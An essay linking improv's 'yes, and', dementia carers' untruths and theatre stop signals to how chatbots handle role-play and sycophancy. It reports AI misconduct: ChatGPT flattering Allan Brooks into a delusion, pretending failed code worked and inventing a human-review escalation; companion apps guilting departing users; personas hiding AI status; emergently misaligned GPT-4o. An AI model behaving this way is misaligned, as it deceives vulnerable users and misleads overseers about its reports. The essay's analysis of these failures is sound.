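*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) compared three styles a chatbot used to correct what people intended to do. It describes trade-offs between keeping people engaged and avoiding reactance, the resistance people feel when told what to do. Politeness also causes a problem for researchers, because a chatbot that redirects people politely may do badly on tests for sycophancy.

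*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from "conversational receptiveness", psychologists' term for language that shows a willingness to engage with somebody else's view. A receptive speaker hedges claims, mentions points of agreement, acknowledges the other person's perspective and puts things positively. A speaker can do all this without giving way. If a user loves a poem that a chatbot thinks is bad, the chatbot can say that it sees the appeal but finds serious flaws. Calling the poem excellent because the user likes it would be sycophantic.

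But tests of social sycophancy, including ELEPHANT, count some of the same features as sycophantic. Isley and colleagues took the 2,000 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and collected replies from people and from four models. They kept only the replies that told the poster they were in the wrong. They gave each reply one point for each of four signs of sycophancy: comforting the user, being indirect, accepting the user's framing and being positive.

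To measure receptiveness, the researchers had a language model score ten features of each reply, then weighted those scores using 2,860 texts that people had already rated. Replies that scored as more sycophantic also tended to score as more receptive (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match), even though all of them disagreed with the poster.

A correlation can't show which features caused the higher sycophancy scores, so Isley and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the human replies to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. A rewrite might acknowledge that the poster was under pressure before saying that they had treated their sister badly. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply. Most of the increase came from comfort and positivity, though indirectness and acceptance of the framing also rose. Some increase was almost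 inevitable because the researchers had told the model to include features that the tests count.

They then ran a preregistered experiment, recording their plan before they collected data. Each of 200 people read five posts, judged whether the writer was in the wrong, and compared an original reply with a more receptive version. Half of the original replies came from people and half from models, and every reply said the post's writer was at fault.

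The receptive versions of human replies scored 1.50 points higher for quality than the originals on a seven-point scale. Participants also thought the writer would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions, and would rather take their own problems to the author of a receptive reply. These preferences held among participants who agreed that the writer was in the wrong, so sympathy for the writer doesn't explain them.

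Rewriting improved the quality of model-written replies by only 0.13 points. These replies were already much more receptive than forum comments, which are often insulting, so there was less to improve. The rewrites may also have been better written in other ways. The experiment is strong evidence that people prefer a courteous "you were wrong" to a rude one, but weak evidence that current chatbots need to be more courteous. It also recorded what people expected others to do, not whether the writers of the posts would have listened.

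Isley and colleagues finally asked whether they could make a model more receptive without making it more deferential. They showed each model a conflict twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral third-person account. Each pair of replies scored 1 if the model blamed the poster less when given the poster's own words, 0 if it blamed the poster more, and 0.5 if the blame was the same. An average above 0.5 means the model tended to side with whoever was talking to it.

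They tried two methods on the two models that were less receptive to begin with. One was to tell the model to be more receptive. The other was to let it write its reply, then have it use a tool to revise the wording without changing the judgement.

| Model | Ordinary reply | Told to be receptive | Judged first, then revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

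Simply asking Claude and Gemini to be receptive moved both towards the user's side. Having them judge first prevented almost all of this shift, and still made Claude's replies 1.4 standard deviations more receptive and Gemini's 2.1, based on the spread among human comments.

The same order could help a chatbot redirect a request. It would first decide what it believes and what it will do, then work out how to say so. But Isley and colleagues tested only moral advice, and the hedging that suits a judgment about a family quarrel would weaken a firm refusal.

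### Improv training for dementia carers

People with dementia often say things that their carers know to be false. A widower may sincerely insist that his wife is on her way home. Some carers now learn improv techniques for these moments.

Emory University's *Improv training* (2025) describes Improving Care Through Improv, a programme that researchers in Georgia run with Dad's Garage, an Atlanta theatre company. The programme teaches carers to use "yes, and" to validate a person's feelings instead of confronting them with harsh facts. If a patient insists that a dead spouse is coming home, the carer might steer the conversation towards happy memories.

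A carer who asks "How did you two meet?" responds to the feeling, as the farmer's partner did when she mentioned the old cat, and neither confirms nor denies that the wife is coming. This isn't quite what improvisers mean by "yes, and", because an improviser would accept the premise and perhaps lay a place for the wife at dinner.

In the main evaluation, *IMPROVING CARE THROUGH IMPROV* (Kemp, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), 40 relatives and friends of people with moderate dementia attended a two-hour session each week for four weeks. Three months after the study began, they felt more capable as carers and less stressed and depressed, and all of them said they were using what they had learned. Kemp and colleagues also measured anxiety, the burden of caring and the patients' quality of life, but don't report a significant improvement in any of these. In *Empathy, Yes, and…, Improving Dementia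 Care Through Improv* (Kemp, Morgan and colleagues, 2025), many carers described a change of mindset, which for some meant not always correcting the person with dementia.

The study had no control group, so the improv may not have caused the benefits. The carers also learned practical facts about dementia and spent eight hours with people in the same position. Kemp and Morgan (2025) report in *Improving Care through Improv* that the group format made the experience better. A support group without improv might have helped just as much.

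A smaller evaluation, *IMPROV FOR CARE* (Almen and Caldwell, 2019), shows why researchers should also measure how the patients are doing. After a six-week course, 15 carers were less depressed and felt less burdened, but they also reported that their relatives' psychiatric symptoms had increased. The course may not have caused the increase, since dementia usually gets worse with time, but a technique that makes carers feel better doesn't necessarily help the people they care for.

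### Kindness or deception

Carers disagree about how far to go along with a false belief. *The use of therapeutic untruths by learning disability nursing students* summarises both positions. Opponents regard these untruths as a betrayal of trust or even a form of abuse. Supporters argue that they can relieve anxiety and may sometimes be needed to prevent harm. Lying is common. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* cites research in which more than 90% of carers said they occasionally lied to the person they looked after.

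Jane Murray, a researcher who worked as a nurse on two dementia wards in north-east England, recorded what staff said. In *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024) collected 250 untruths from 63 staff during 338 hours of observation. They counted anything short of the whole truth as a lie and sorted the examples into six categories.

One category, banter, is very close to shared pretence. A healthcare assistant told a patient that her job that day was to sit with "you lovely young ladies", and the patient laughed and asked who she meant by young. Both knew the description wasn't true. Murray and colleagues regard banter as the only category without deceit.

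"Going along with" a patient's belief looks similar to accepting an offer in improv. An agitated patient said that her friend, a barrister, was coming from Leeds. The assistant replied that they would make him a cup of tea when he arrived, since Leeds was a long way away. An improviser would recognise this as a good "yes, and" because it accepts the barrister and adds the tea. But unlike an improv partner, the patient believed the visit was real.

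In an example of avoidance, a patient whose wife had died asked where she was. The nurse replied that she hadn't seen his wife and would let him know as soon as she did. Partial compliance by a chatbot is similar, since most of the words are true but the reply as a whole is misleading.

Murray and colleagues found that untruths worked best when staff were warm, acknowledged the patient's feelings and meant to meet the patient's needs. They conclude that truth should be the starting point but that lying can be useful. Their evidence mostly concerns whether patients calmed down straight away, and Murray judged the staff's motives as well as the patients' reactions. Kindness also doesn't settle whether a lie was right. In one case a nurse kindly offered a patient "a little drink" that was really paracetamol, and the patient took it without having a chance to refuse the medicine.

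For *To Lie or Not to Lie*, Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020) held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone thought it was unacceptable to lie deliberately to deceive, but they would sometimes accept a "good lie", provided the carer knew the person and wanted to reduce their distress.

### Advice on false beliefs and delusions

The *MHF dementia truth inquiry report* (2016), from a British inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, gives carers a more practical way to choose a response. It arranges the options on a scale from truth to lies and advises carers to start as close to the whole truth as possible. It compares untruths to psychiatric drugs, because carers should use both cautiously and only after trying other approaches. The replies in the table are invented examples for a widower who asks when his wife will be home.

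| Response | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Telling the whole truth | "She died three years ago. I'm so sorry." |
| Looking for another meaning | "Are you missing her? What would you like to tell her?" |
| Distracting | "Come and help me water the tomatoes." |
| Going along with it | "What shall we cook for her?" |
| Lying | "She's just phoned. She'll be back at six." |

Carers can often redirect people without saying anything false. A social worker quoted in *Service-level and practitioner-level recommendations for better care of people with dementia* noticed that clients who set out to visit their dead parents often felt insecure at home and wanted reassurance, so the social worker looks for the need behind the journey. In *Navigating dementia care*, a study of families in Lima, a carer describes a mother who wanted to buy fish at seven in the evening. The carer walked with her to the stall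 and showed her that it had closed, and she was happy to go home. This took longer than lying to her, but she could see for herself why she couldn't buy the fish.

Some false beliefs are too dangerous to go along with. *Dementia and the Truth* (2014) gives the example of a patient who believes their spouse is an impostor. Challenging this belief can cause great distress, but agreeing with it might turn the patient against the person who looks after them. It is safer to respond to the fear by staying with the patient and asking what would make them feel better.

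Families of people with psychosis usually hear similar advice, which is to neither argue about a delusion nor confirm it. A brother might say, "I don't think anyone is following you, but I can see you're terrified, and I'll stay here tonight." Going along with a delusion is riskier in psychosis than in dementia because the person may have no memory loss. They may remember the agreement and act on it, or recover and feel betrayed. Someone with severe dementia may forget that their wife has died and hear the news as if for the first time whenever a carer corrects them. This is the best argument for sparing them the truth, and it doesn't apply to most people who use chatbots.

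The chatbot still doesn't know whether the user with the flatmate is right about the tracker, deluded or mistaken. Checking the phone is a sensible redirection in all three cases. If the check finds nothing and the user insists that the tracker must be well hidden, the chatbot shouldn't keep suggesting more elaborate searches. It could say that the check found no sign of tracking, ask how the user has been sleeping, and suggest talking to somebody they trust.

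A chatbot also can't meet the conditions that the Irish focus groups set for a good lie. It usually knows little about the person typing and can't see whether a comforting falsehood has calmed them or led them to confront the flatmate. It can still follow the inquiry's advice to start with the truth, and it can look for the need behind the request without pretending to share the belief.

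## Stopping the scene: consent, stop signals and breaking character

Redirecting an offer keeps a scene going, but sometimes a performer needs the scene to stop. Her partner might be gripping her arm too hard, or might have turned the third scene in a row into a seduction. Critics of "yes, and" argue that the rule teaches people to put up with such things, and many improv schools now teach ways to stop a scene. A chatbot playing a character may also need to stop, usually for the user's sake.

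### Whose offers the group accepts

Performers often make competing offers, and a scene can use only some of them, so "yes, and" may be less fair than it sounds, even though it binds everyone equally. Seham's (2001) history of Chicago improv, *Whose Improv Is It Anyway?*, examined how race and gender affected performers' power on stage. Early improvisers hoped that spontaneous group work would free everyone who took part, but Seham argues that successful improv comedy often depends on some improvisers being "literally freer than others". The first Chicago companies rarely discussed race or gender, and often left out people who didn't fit the group. Spolin had taught that group agreement included each player's right to choose, but Seham found that balancing agreement with individual choice caused a lot of friction.

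The Mary Sue's *How Do Funny Women “Do” Gender On Stage?* describes a scene in which a woman came on as a character in a business setting and a line of dialogue turned her into a prostitute. Strictly, that line was a block, because it cancelled the character she had offered. But once it was spoken, the rule of agreement required her to accept it. She was visibly hurt but played along to support her teammates. An improviser who blocks boldly enough can make the person he blocked look like the one breaking the rule if she refuses.

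Büch, a white improviser himself, writes in *Spacing Whiteness in Improv* (2022) that academics ignored Seham's book and that most white improvisers despised it for calling out racism and sexism. In American Theatre's *Improv So White* (2019), Shaun Landry, who co-founded an African American improv troupe, recalled that she could count Chicago's Black improvisers on one hand around 1990, in the period Seham covered.

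### Harassment and the pressure to agree

Beginners may find it especially hard to refuse. In *Is improv a man's game?* (British Comedy Guide, 2018), a performer says that nearly every female improviser she knows has struggled through a scene that made her uncomfortable, usually early in her career. She had learned to say yes and be supportive if a partner made a scene sexual to get a laugh. A 2016 post on People and Chairs asks how students who have learned not to censor themselves can tell when somebody has crossed a line.

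By then, women in Los Angeles comedy had begun naming men they accused of harassment and assault. According to BuzzFeed's *Standing Up to Sexual Harassment and Assault*, prominent theatres barred at least three of them. Paste's *The Death of an Improv Theater* (2018) recounts that iO West, the Los Angeles branch of the theatre once called ImprovOlympic, parted with its artistic director in 2016 amid allegations of sexual harassment. According to Rice (2016), *Former Intern Who Claims iO Blew Off Her Sexual Harassment Comes Forward*, a former intern said she had reported harassment there to the theatre's co-founder, Charna Halpern, in 2007, and that Halpern had dismissed her complaint. Halpern replied that she never received the call. She told Chicagoist (2016) that she had received three or four complaints in 15 years and considered about two of them real.

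Halpern also co-wrote *Truth in Comedy*, the book that made agreement an unbreakable rule. INDY Week argues that this rule can make it hard to stop inappropriate behaviour while it is happening. That claim is easier to defend than blaming the rule for the harassment itself, which goes too far. Harassment is also common in industries that have no "yes, and" rule, and much of what these women reported happened off stage.

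Actors outside improv face similar pressure. *Resisting “Yes, And” Culture and Learning to Say No*, an actor's essay in HowlRound, describes performers who take unsafe or badly paid work because they fear being replaced. One reader of the essay remembers a circle game in which players ask each other for permission to cross. The reader had played it since childhood and always answered yes. When a teacher finally allowed "no", the reader found it hard to tell what they wanted to do.

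A teacher can create this pressure without meaning to. *Do We Get More Points if We Take Bigger Risks?* (Savard, 2023) describes a writing exercise in which acting students drew maps of their bodies and the stories they held there. One student began to cry and left the room, then told classmates, "I should be able to do this." Someone close to the student had died just over a month earlier. One of Savard's prompts had asked where grief lived in the body, and the class hadn't discussed what students could leave out. Savard uses the phrase "say yes to survive", from another teacher, Kim Shively, to describe what students do in this position.

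### What "yes" commits a performer to

Many improvisers reply that these students have learned the rule wrongly. In *Accept & Build*, Mead, an improv teacher, imagines a man who opens a scene with "You love giving me kisses, don't you?" His partner has to accept only that a man is standing there asking for a kiss. She can tell him that they haven't kissed since they broke up six months ago. Mead now calls the rule "accept and build", so that beginners don't hear "yes" and think they have to kiss him.

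Patrick Short, who manages an improv company in Portland, agrees with Hines that the character may say no but the performer should not. He says a performer's "no" usually comes from panic, from pushing an agenda or from ignoring other people's ideas. This is useful advice about nerves, but it doesn't answer the critics. It leaves the performer no way to refuse, even if she is panicking because her partner has just grabbed her.

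In the passage reprinted in *Is It OK to Say 'No' In an Improv Scene?*, Hines himself makes an exception for physical intrusions, such as shouting in a partner's face. Hoopla's *Code of Conduct for Teachers* tells people to collaborate unless it is unsafe or demeaning, and to stop the scene if in doubt. Together with Mead's reading, these exceptions give the best version of the reply, which is that "yes, and" settles what is true in the story but doesn't entitle anyone to a performer's body or her willingness to carry on.

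Refusing in character is still a poor way to stop a real problem. Suppose the man leans in for the kiss anyway, and his partner shouts, "Get off me!" He may think she has given him a strong line and play the scene harder. Her words, like the nips Bateson saw the monkeys exchange, mean something different when they are part of play. Jocelyn Tiner, who founded an improv group in Dallas, told BroadwayWorld in 2018 that she may well have worked with people who only acted as if they were comfortable, and that she wouldn't have known. A performer who wants to stop therefore needs a signal that her partner can't mistake for a line.

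### Agreeing on limits beforehand

Theatres have taken many of their ideas about consent from intimacy coordinators, who help actors rehearse kisses, nudity and simulated sex. *Intimacy in Improv* (Richardson, 2024) describes how an acting teacher adapted these ideas for unscripted work. The central idea is C.R.I.S.P., an account of consent from the training company Intimacy Directors and Coordinators. The company based it on Planned Parenthood's F.R.I.E.S., in which consent must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific.

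The company dropped "freely given" and "enthusiastic" because it thinks actors can't honestly promise either to somebody with power over their careers. Even a kind director can punish an actor, and an actor who has met an unkind one may be afraid to refuse. The last column of the table applies C.R.I.S.P. to an imaginary class in which two students improvise a reunion between lovers.

| Consent is | What this requires | In the class |
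|---|---|---|
| Considered | The group has discussed power and other pressures | The teacher, who also marks the students, says that skipping the scene won't affect their marks |
| Reversible | Anyone can withdraw at any time | A student who agreed to a hug on Monday can refuse one on Tuesday |
| Informed | Everyone has the relevant information | The teacher warns them that the scene may involve touch |
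| Specific | The information describes the actual activity | They discuss "a hug around the shoulders", since "some contact" could mean anything |
| Participatory | The people affected help decide | The students work out the hug together |

Improvisers can't fully meet the third and fourth conditions, because nobody knows what will happen in the scene, but they can agree to rule some things out. HUGE Theater's *Student Handbook for festivals, intensives and one-day classes* reserves some topics and behaviour for teams that rehearse regularly and have agreed to them. In a one-day class, the teacher ends scenes on those topics, and students can stop them too.

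Richardson also has new students practise negotiating. They walk around shaking hands with everyone they pass, then do it again while agreeing on details such as which hand to use, and finally negotiate without speaking. The last round teaches them to notice when somebody is uncomfortable but hasn't said so.

### Signals that stop a scene

No list of limits can cover everything, so performers also need a way to stop once a scene has begun. Richardson teaches students to signal with a British Sign Language sign, such as "safety" or "centre", or with an exaggerated stage bow. A student can use one of these signals to leave a group exercise while the others carry on, or to stop a scene.

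Other teachers use a word as the stop signal. Under Pacific Lutheran University's *Consent Based Practices* (2022), anyone in the theatre and dance department who feels physically or emotionally unsafe can pause the action by saying "Lutes". Lindsay Goldapp, who was about to open a comedy theatre in Dallas when BroadwayWorld interviewed her, planned to let classes use a funny word. She had noticed that improvisers dread ruining the fun.

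Amanda Rose Villarreal, whose work inspired Richardson's signs, found a way for actors to get help without stopping the show. Villarreal was training actors for immersive performances, where untrained visitors move through the story and talk to the characters. Some visitors assume that performers have no say in what happens to them. Richardson recalls customers in a queue who touched performers without asking. Villarreal's actors learned to listen for the word "rebels". When an actor said it, castmates came over to support them or gently suggested that the visitors move on to another part of the experience.

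The word "Rebels" was part of the story, so visitors could hear it without realising anything was wrong, but to the rest of the cast it meant that the actor had already left the fiction. Richardson didn't adopt this method for classes, because students would have to learn a new word for every fictional world they created.

### Tools from live role-play

Players of live-action role-play, or larp, have developed a larger set of signals. They act out characters in person, sometimes for days, and usually without an audience. *Larp Safety Design Fundamentals* (Koljonen, 2020) explains how the main signals work. The table also includes the X-Card, which John Stavropoulos created for tabletop role-playing games and describes in *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games*.

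| Signal | What the player does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop word | Calls out an agreed word, such as "hold" | Everyone within earshot repeats it and stops until the emergency is over |
| OK check-in | Makes the diver's "OK" sign at another player | Play continues if the other player gives a thumbs up; a level hand or thumbs down means they need help to leave |
| Tap-out | Taps a partner's arm twice | Both stop, and the player who tapped either leaves or continues at a lower intensity |
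| Lookdown | Holds a flat hand in front of the eyes and looks down | The player leaves, and nobody asks why |
| "Battery low" | Says this while playing an android | The character has a reason within the story to leave |
| X-Card | Taps or holds up a card | The group edits out the content |

These designs take embarrassment into account. In the OK check-in, a level hand means "I'm not sure", but other players treat it as a no, because people find it easier to say "meh" than to admit they are suffering. A player who taps out doesn't give a reason. Koljonen points out that if tapping out were allowed only for past trauma, nobody would do it, since it would reveal the trauma. In her workshops, players practise answering "thank you" when somebody states a limit, because people who feel rejected often lash out.

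Each signal also fails in some situations. A player can't tap out of something that has already happened, so a game that relies on tapping out also needs a rule against surprises, such as grabbing someone from behind. The OK sign is useless in a dark room or a crowded fight. Koljonen insists that players practise every signal together beforehand. Otherwise they probably won't use it, and she considers an unused signal worse than none, because players will feel safer than they are.

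### Whether the tools work

Most of the evidence for these tools comes from the people who teach them. Richardson noticed that students joined in more and explored difficult topics more deeply once they had a way to stop. One student who didn't want to act in scenes about sex became much more engaged, even in other classes, after Richardson offered different scenes from the same script, though Richardson admits it is hard to credit this to a single conversation. Villarreal reported that student actors felt able to set limits without spoiling the performance. Koljonen has consistently found that players become braver when they know they can leave. Savard has never systematically tested a similar set of classroom tools, and so makes no general claims for them.

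The *International Journal of Role-Playing*'s *Special Issue on Consent in Analog Role-Playing Games* (2025) treats it as an open question whether safety tools can limit harm at all. It describes a player who found the X-Card itself distressing because its "no questions asked" rule resembled the way abusers silence people. The silence that protects Koljonen's players hurt this player, so the group developed a way to talk openly about painful material when it came up.

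A good test of stop signals would be to ask all the players privately, after every scene, whether they had wanted it to stop and whether they had signalled. If fewer people in trained groups than in untrained groups wanted to stop but stayed silent, the signals would be working. This would be better than counting how often people use a signal, because a class that stops ten scenes might have more problems than a class that stops none, or its students might just be less afraid to speak up.

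### Rules for chatbots that play characters

Theatre's stop signals mainly protect performers. In a chatbot's scenes, the people at risk are users and outsiders who never agreed to take part. A user playing a detective may start to believe that his real neighbours are spying on him. Another may ask the chatbot to play a chemist who explains how to make a poison. In both cases the chatbot may have to stop a scene the user is enjoying, which makes its role closer to that of the teacher at HUGE than to that of the frightened performer.

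OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, permits role-play. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI asked models to pause and clarify if a user showed signs of confusing interactive fiction with reality. This resembles the OK check-in, except that the model can judge only from the user's words.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It compares Claude to a good actor, who makes ethical choices about which parts to play and keeps the same values in all of them. Claude may use another name and personality if a company asks it to, but it must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. The word "sincerely" matters because a user can set up a game in which Claude plays a human. If the user's character then asks Claude's character whether he is a robot, Claude can say "no" as part of the story, but that answer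 is a lie if the user has really begun to wonder whether Claude is an AI.

The chatbot has to guess whether a question comes from the user or from the user's character. Larp players solve this problem by agreeing on a signal before they start, and users could do the same by telling the chatbot that anything in brackets comes from them. Few users will think of this, and those who have lost track of the fiction are especially unlikely to. Allan Brooks, whose long conversation with ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a great discovery, repeatedly asked it for a reality check, but he was not playing a game that he could step out of. Role-players have not solved this problem for chatbots either. Hirt and Lee note in *Adventurers and Algorithms* that the common safety frameworks for tabletop games don't consider AI tools.

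Tests suggest that models often stay in a role when they should leave it. Alex Diep (2025), in *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, told 16 open models to act as professionals and asked where their expertise came from. When first asked, models playing a financial adviser said they were AI about 31% of the time, but models playing a neurosurgeon did so only about 4% of the time, although a patient has at least as much reason to want the truth. The models were following instructions, and a blunter question such as "Are you a real person?" might have produced more honest answers, but people who believe they are talking to a surgeon have no reason to ask it.

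Companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or partners, can also resist when the user tries to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how chatbots on six popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. Some characters described grabbing the user's arm. A larp player who did that after a partner had tapped out would be breaking a basic rule of the game. Saying goodbye is the one stop signal that every user already knows, so a chatbot should accept it immediately, even if its character would want the user to stay.

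### Ending conversations and disclosing AI

A chatbot can also end the conversation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer app in August 2025. Claude may use it when the user asks it to, or as a last resort when the user keeps demanding harmful content or being abusive after Claude has tried several times to redirect the conversation. Anthropic told the models not to use it when someone might be about to hurt themselves or others. The user can start a new conversation straight away, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

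Unusually, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations mainly to protect the model. The company doesn't know whether Claude has experiences that matter morally, but in tests Claude had shown what looked like distress at harmful requests, and ending a few extreme conversations has little downside. If Claude does have such experiences, this ability is the nearest thing a chatbot has to a performer's stop signal. It does little to protect outsiders, because a determined user can open another chat.

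Some laws specify when a chatbot must disclose that it isn't human, rather than leaving that decision to the chatbot. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California's law followed in January 2026. It requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break.

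These notices work more like theatre lights than like a performer breaking character, because they come on whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. That makes them reliable, but they may come at the wrong moment, since a user can become very distressed in much less than three hours. Many people attached to a companion already know that it is software, so telling them again may change nothing.

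### Whether there is a performer to step out

All these rules assume that a chatbot can drop a character and speak as itself. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds questioned this in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which Stafford quotes at length. They start from the base model, before developers train it to be an assistant. It can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone, pleasant or not. Shanahan and colleagues think that users who trick a chatbot into making threats have only got it to play a nastier character, not exposed its real nature. In their view "it is role play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath.

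If a chatbot is always playing a part, then one that stops playing a pirate and says "I'm an AI, and I'm worried about you" has only switched to another part. An improviser who stops a scene because her arm hurts is in real pain and really worried, but the chatbot could say its sentence without any worry behind it.

But the chatbot may be able to stop a scene without a hidden self, as long as it dependably returns to one role, the assistant, whose rules override those of any other character. A user in danger gets the same help from a reliable assistant whether or not there is a self behind the role. Researchers can therefore set aside that philosophical question and test how stable the assistant role is.

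In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models playing 275 characters. They found that the main difference between characters was how closely each one resembled the trained assistant, which let them measure how far a model moved from that role during a conversation. Models stayed close to it while helping with code, but drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. When the researchers kept the activity from moving too far from the assistant role, it became harder to use a persona to trick the models into harmful behaviour.

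So training has made the assistant a default character, at least in these models, and researchers can locate and reinforce it. But it is least stable in emotional conversations, where a user is most likely to need the chatbot to break character. Further training can also damage it. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the resulting model sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans, whereas playing a role does not usually change an actor's views on unrelated subjects.

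A developer therefore shouldn't rely on the character to detect when it has gone too far. Villarreal's actors had castmates listening for "rebels", and the teacher at HUGE can end a scene that both students want to continue. Similarly, a company can add a button that stops the role-play without any input from the character, or run a separate program that reads the conversation and interrupts it. That program won't have spent hours playing the role, though it can also make mistakes.

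## How accepted offers build up over a long conversation

The longer a scene or role-play goes on, the harder it is for the participants to stop it. Each accepted offer becomes a fact that later lines have to fit, and after enough of them a sensible reply can look like a block. Improvisers build scenes this way on purpose, but someone outside the scene usually ends it.

### Heightening and the game of the scene

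Early in a scene, improvisers look for the first unusual thing that happens. If they build on it, it becomes a pattern, which they call the "game of the scene". In *The Upright Citizens Brigade Comedy Improvisation Manual*, Besser, Roberts and Walsh define it as consistent behaviour that breaks with what people expect in everyday life. They write that the nature of a game is "to take away options". This makes the scene easier to perform because the players can stop searching for new jokes. The players can't plan a game because, according to *Finding the Game in Improvised Theater*, its rules "do not exist until the story begins".

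Heightening means making the pattern stronger or stranger with each turn. In an example from the improv company The Free Association, a lawyer asks to bring her cat to court to help with a case. Next she wants to bring her dog, who is very intuitive. Then she brings a horse, and finally a field of cows. Players find each step by asking, "If this is true, what else is true?"

Suppose another player is the court clerk. When the lawyer mentions the cat, the clerk can say the court doesn't allow animals, and the two can argue about the rule. Once the cows have arrived, he can still complain about the smell. But if he now says there are no cows, he wrecks the scene, as the diner would by denying that there was a restaurant after the manager had arrived.

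Hoopla Impro calls a scene "Crazy Town" when it has become too weird too quickly and nobody is reacting realistically. A player can prevent this without blocking anyone by playing a sensible character, such as a clerk who complains about the cows in the scene. But the complaint also confirms that the cows are there. Similarly, a chatbot that tells a user to eat something before he saves the world confirms his belief that he is saving it.

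### Who ends a scene

Improvisers call ending a scene an "edit". A director or host can make one, and in longer shows the other players can too. They might run across the front of the stage, which is called a sweep, or tap a performer on the shoulder to remove that character. A scene can also end when the lights go out.

Castmates watching from the side can judge a scene better than the performers in it, who are busy thinking of their next lines. People and Chairs tells castmates who think "Someone should edit this" to think "I should edit this" instead, and says the best moment to end the scene is usually even earlier. The performers must then accept the ending. The Second City's *How to End Improv Scenes Without Being a D!@k* includes the rule "Never Deny a Sweep or a Blackout", along with a first-hand account of an improviser who responded to a sweep by screaming "No!"

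A private chat has no castmates, director or lighting operator to end the scene. The user can close the window, but a user absorbed in the story is in the same position as a performer in the middle of a scene. Chatbots also don't get tired as performers do, which is one reason Helen Toner, in an essay for TIME, calls them improv machines instead of improv actors. Another is that there is no person behind the persona.

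### Allan Brooks and the formula

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT over 21 days. He came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. The New York Times reconstructed what happened from a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. Its article, by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, also appeared in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

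The conversation began when Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi, after his son had shown him a video about it. It moved on to physics, and Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Toner, who reviewed the transcript for the Times, thinks this was the turning point. Until then ChatGPT had been fairly accurate, but now it began to flatter Brooks.

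What followed looks a lot like heightening. ChatGPT said a vague idea of Brooks's about numbers and time was revolutionary. A revolutionary idea ought to have uses, and ChatGPT suggested several, including breaking codes. It then claimed a simulation had cracked the encryption that protects global payments. If that was true, the internet was in danger, so Brooks wrote to security experts and government agencies to warn them. Only one person replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT said the others were silent because his findings were so serious, and later told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

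ChatGPT had started by writing real programs to test the formula. When they got nowhere, it pretended they had worked. An actor can crack a code on stage just by saying it's cracked, but Brooks needed a working program and didn't have the expertise to notice that ChatGPT's didn't work.

He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci. It treated his doubt as another offer to build on. Toner explains that by then the story was about a groundbreaking new kind of mathematics, and that telling him to get some sleep would have been a "pretty lame" next line.

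Brooks's friends could have acted like castmates watching from the side, but some were drawn in too. When he joked to his best friend about becoming rich, the friend replied, "You might be onto something!"

To test whether other chatbots would have done better, Hill and Freedman gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash parts of the conversation and asked each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. In one message, Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day. Both models told him to eat, but they also confirmed his supposed breakthroughs and so, in improv terms, accepted his offer. They had seen fewer than 20 earlier messages, so a model can evidently be drawn into a story without three weeks of history.

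Gemini also helped Brooks stop believing in what he and ChatGPT had built. Near the end of the three weeks, he described it to the version of Gemini he used for work and asked about it. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks took this answer back to ChatGPT, which admitted after a long exchange that it was not real.

Hill and Freedman attribute the difference to Gemini receiving the whole scenario in the first message, instead of accepting it piece by piece. That is plausible, but this wasn't a controlled comparison. Brooks wrote the summary himself, when he was already looking for a qualified opinion, and his wording may have affected Gemini's answer.

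It is also unclear how ill Brooks was. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. His therapist, who met him afterwards, didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

### The report that went nowhere

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the transcript with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that when Brooks realised the truth, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review. Brooks asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT said it had also raised an alarm manually. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

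ChatGPT made all of this up, including the reviewer, when Brooks was asking for somebody outside the conversation to step in. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether any automatic alarm has gone off.

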